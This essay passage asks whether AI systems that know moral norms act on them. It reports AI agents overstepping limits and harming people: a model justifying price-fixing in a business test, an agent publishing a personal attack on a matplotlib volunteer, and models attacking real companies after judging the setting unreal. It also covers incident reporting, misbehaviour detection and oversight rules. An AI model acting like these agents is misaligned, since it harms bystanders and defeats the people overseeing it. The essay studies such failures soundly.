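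Anthropic also mentions a simpler example from a business test, in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices although it had earlier called the practice unethical. This comes close to showing directly that a model can state a norm and break it, but the setting was artificial, and the model may have assumed that ordinary standards did not apply.

### A public attack on a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that his rejection of it was routine, because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", for which the agent later apologised.

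The agent's anonymous operator later shared what he said was the file that defined its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It also contained the rule "Don't be an asshole." If the file is genuine, the agent had the relevant norm in writing but had to judge almost entirely for itself what the norm required.

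The article relied on another norm, that people should speak up against discrimination. A model that has read many accounts of unfair exclusion could easily fit a rejected contribution into that pattern. It would then have known the norm but misjudged whether it applied, partly because of a file with instructions not to back down. The apology doesn't show that the model understood this at the time, since a language model can write a fluent apology for almost anything.

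This explanation assumes that the agent acted on its own. Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that it did, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The operator denied directing it and said he had given the agent very little supervision. He had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model wrote the article.

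### What incidents leave out

Incident data covers only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to report. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 of them. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post, so a comparison of the companies would mostly measure how much each one publishes. METR chose 18 others from its own tests because they looked interesting in a quick review. METR can't rule out much worse cases that companies missed or didn't disclose. The list includes only agents that clearly acted against the user's intention, so it can't show how often agents cause harm because they don't know the relevant norm.

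Some incidents become public late or through people outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it classed as critical. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki. OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose this because it was similar to cases it had already shared. That may be a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but outsiders would need to know about similar cases to count how often they happen.

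Incident counts also need to be compared with the number of times nothing went wrong. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found four incidents, or one in 120 million. That rate is almost meaningless as a measure of the models' restraint, because most of those records gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. The useful comparison would be with the number of runs in which a model had a real way out and no legitimate way to finish its task, but nobody has published that number. The reports on Waymo also don't mention how many traffic breaks its cars have waited behind without trouble.

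Even a well-recorded incident is only one run of a system that might have acted differently. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because one of the models, an internal research model, appeared to show good judgment when it stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when staff later restarted it from earlier points.

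Outsiders who want to investigate an incident depend on whoever holds the records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators. Press reports are a poor substitute for these records. For example, Ars Technica withdrew its own story about the attack on Shambaugh because it contained quotations that an AI had made up, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

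Developers can reduce the selection problem by searching ordinary use for misbehaviour. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI uses models to detect misbehaviour from users' responses. This should find many small failures that would never make the news, though it will tend to miss failures that users mind but don't mention.

### Knowing and caring

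Soares's point that a machine could understand its makers and have no motive to do what they intended is an older one. In 2013 Rob Bensinger summed it up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought that the makers of a very capable AI could simply tell it to be friendly, because an AI that didn't understand the request would be too stupid to do much harm and one that did would comply. Bensinger replied that an AI could understand the request and still have other aims. Knowing what people meant would change its behaviour only if doing what they meant was already one of its aims.

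*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates a related fear with an imaginary machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. To be safe, the user adds a button to press if he regrets a wish, and the machine avoids any future in which he presses it. A burning beam falls on him before he can reach the button. As in Soares's examples, the specification was incomplete, because it didn't exclude futures in which he regrets the wish but can't press the button.

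Language models seem to have weakened part of this fear. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes understanding human values from the more useful ability to give developers reliable judgments of how good any outcome would be. An AI that only understood people's values might lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, generally answered when asked, and Barnett thought its judgments were already close to a person's. He argued that developers could now get much of a full specification of human values by asking a model, whereas writing one by hand had looked like a major obstacle. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values. For everyday cases, later models' high scores on predicting norms support his argument.

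Some of his opponents replied that they had worried about making a capable AI care about people, and had never expected it to have trouble understanding them. They argued that a system's false beliefs get corrected because they lead to bad predictions, but that nothing corrects its aims in the same way. Pretraining penalises a model for failing to predict a family's shock, but not for being indifferent to the family.

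Others thought that judgment about as good as a person's would not be enough. If a powerful system searched for the outcome that such a judge rated highest, it would tend to find one that the judge had rated highly by mistake, just as Soares's happiness machine found the animatronic dolls. This objection is strongest for systems that push a single score as high as possible. It applies much less to a model drafting a letter of condolence, which does much less searching for whatever its own judgment rates highest.

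Defenders of Barnett's side can add that language models not only understand instructions but usually carry them out as people intended. Bensinger's argument also best fits a machine whose programmers write its aims separately from its knowledge. Training on human text and human ratings shapes a language model's knowledge and behaviour together, so a model that knows what people want may fail to act on it less often than he feared.

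The 2026 incidents show that AI systems sometimes know a norm and don't act on it, though there is little sign that an alien goal was the cause. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had any goal beyond completing the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 pursued a goal people had given it, but gave that goal far too much weight compared with the harm to strangers. This resembles the machine in Yudkowsky's essay in one respect, but telling that machine plainly that the house was real would not have stopped it.

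### People who know right from wrong

Some philosophers would deny that the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it can exist, because they think anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. *Superintelligence 9*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, discusses this as an objection to Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A follower of David Hume would answer that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Bostrom argues, without relying on that theory, that a strong enough goal could outweigh any motive that came from beliefs, and that a system might be very good at achieving its goals without forming such beliefs.

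People with psychopathic traits seem to be a natural test of whether someone can know a norm and not act on it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record. All three groups showed the same pattern, judging it less acceptable to harm someone through direct physical contact than from a distance, even when either act would save more lives.

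The title claims more than the study measured. The study tested judgments, and the "don't care" part came from what researchers already knew about such offenders. The groups were also small, with 14 and 35 people. At those sizes, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The study found no difference, but it could have missed a moderate one.

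Other studies disagree about whether people with psychopathy make normal moral judgments. James Blair (1995) found that offenders with psychopathy failed to separate moral rules from conventional ones, a distinction that preschool children make. They treated the conventional rules as moral too, and Blair suspected that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tried to prevent this by telling 109 offenders in advance that half of the listed acts were moral violations. Overall psychopathy scores then didn't predict how well the offenders identified the violations, although some individual traits did.

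Using the same kind of dilemma as Cima and colleagues, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that offenders with psychopathy and low anxiety were more willing than others to endorse harming someone directly for the greater good. A later pooled analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues (2018) found a real but small connection between psychopathic traits and moral judgment. Such a small difference in judgment seems unlikely to explain all the difference in conduct, so the evidence modestly favours a gap between knowing and acting.

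Even so, evidence from prisoners is weak evidence about machines. An offender who gives the expected answers may understand why cruelty is wrong or may only have learned what people say about it, and a language model's test score is ambiguous in the same way. Claude Fable 5's price-fixing is more direct evidence about language models than any study of prisoners.

### Using what a model already knows

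Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee good behaviour, but the knowledge still matters because developers can't direct a system towards something it can't represent, as with privacy in the care home. Claude Opus 4.7 provides some real-world evidence for this. Clues that nobody had authorised its attack made it much less likely to continue, and such clues could have this effect only on a system with some idea of authorisation.

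Anthropic's constitution for Claude depends heavily on this kind of knowledge. Askell and Carlsmith use words like "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses, without defining them. They care more about whether Claude handles real situations well than about whether it can defend a moral theory. By default, they want it to keep to norms that nearly everyone shares, such as telling the truth and keeping commitments. They want it to distrust any of its own reasoning that leads to a conclusion in serious conflict with those norms. A system like AlphaZero couldn't use any of this advice because it lacks the background knowledge.

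Askell and Carlsmith also prepare for the possibility that the advice won't be enough. They ask Claude, for now, to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment, because training might have given it mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. They wouldn't need this rule if they thought that understanding ethics guaranteed ethical behaviour.

The constitution covers the kind of mistake that Claude Mythos 5 made. When a task is blocked, it tells Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply, and to consider what would happen if the situation were real. Anthropic had written this norm down months before it disclosed the incident, and the model's own words show that it knew a real attack would be wrong, so restating the norm would probably not help much.

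Further training may help more. Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating that they were in a simulation. Because they were right, the test can't show what they would have done if they had mistaken a real setting for a simulation.
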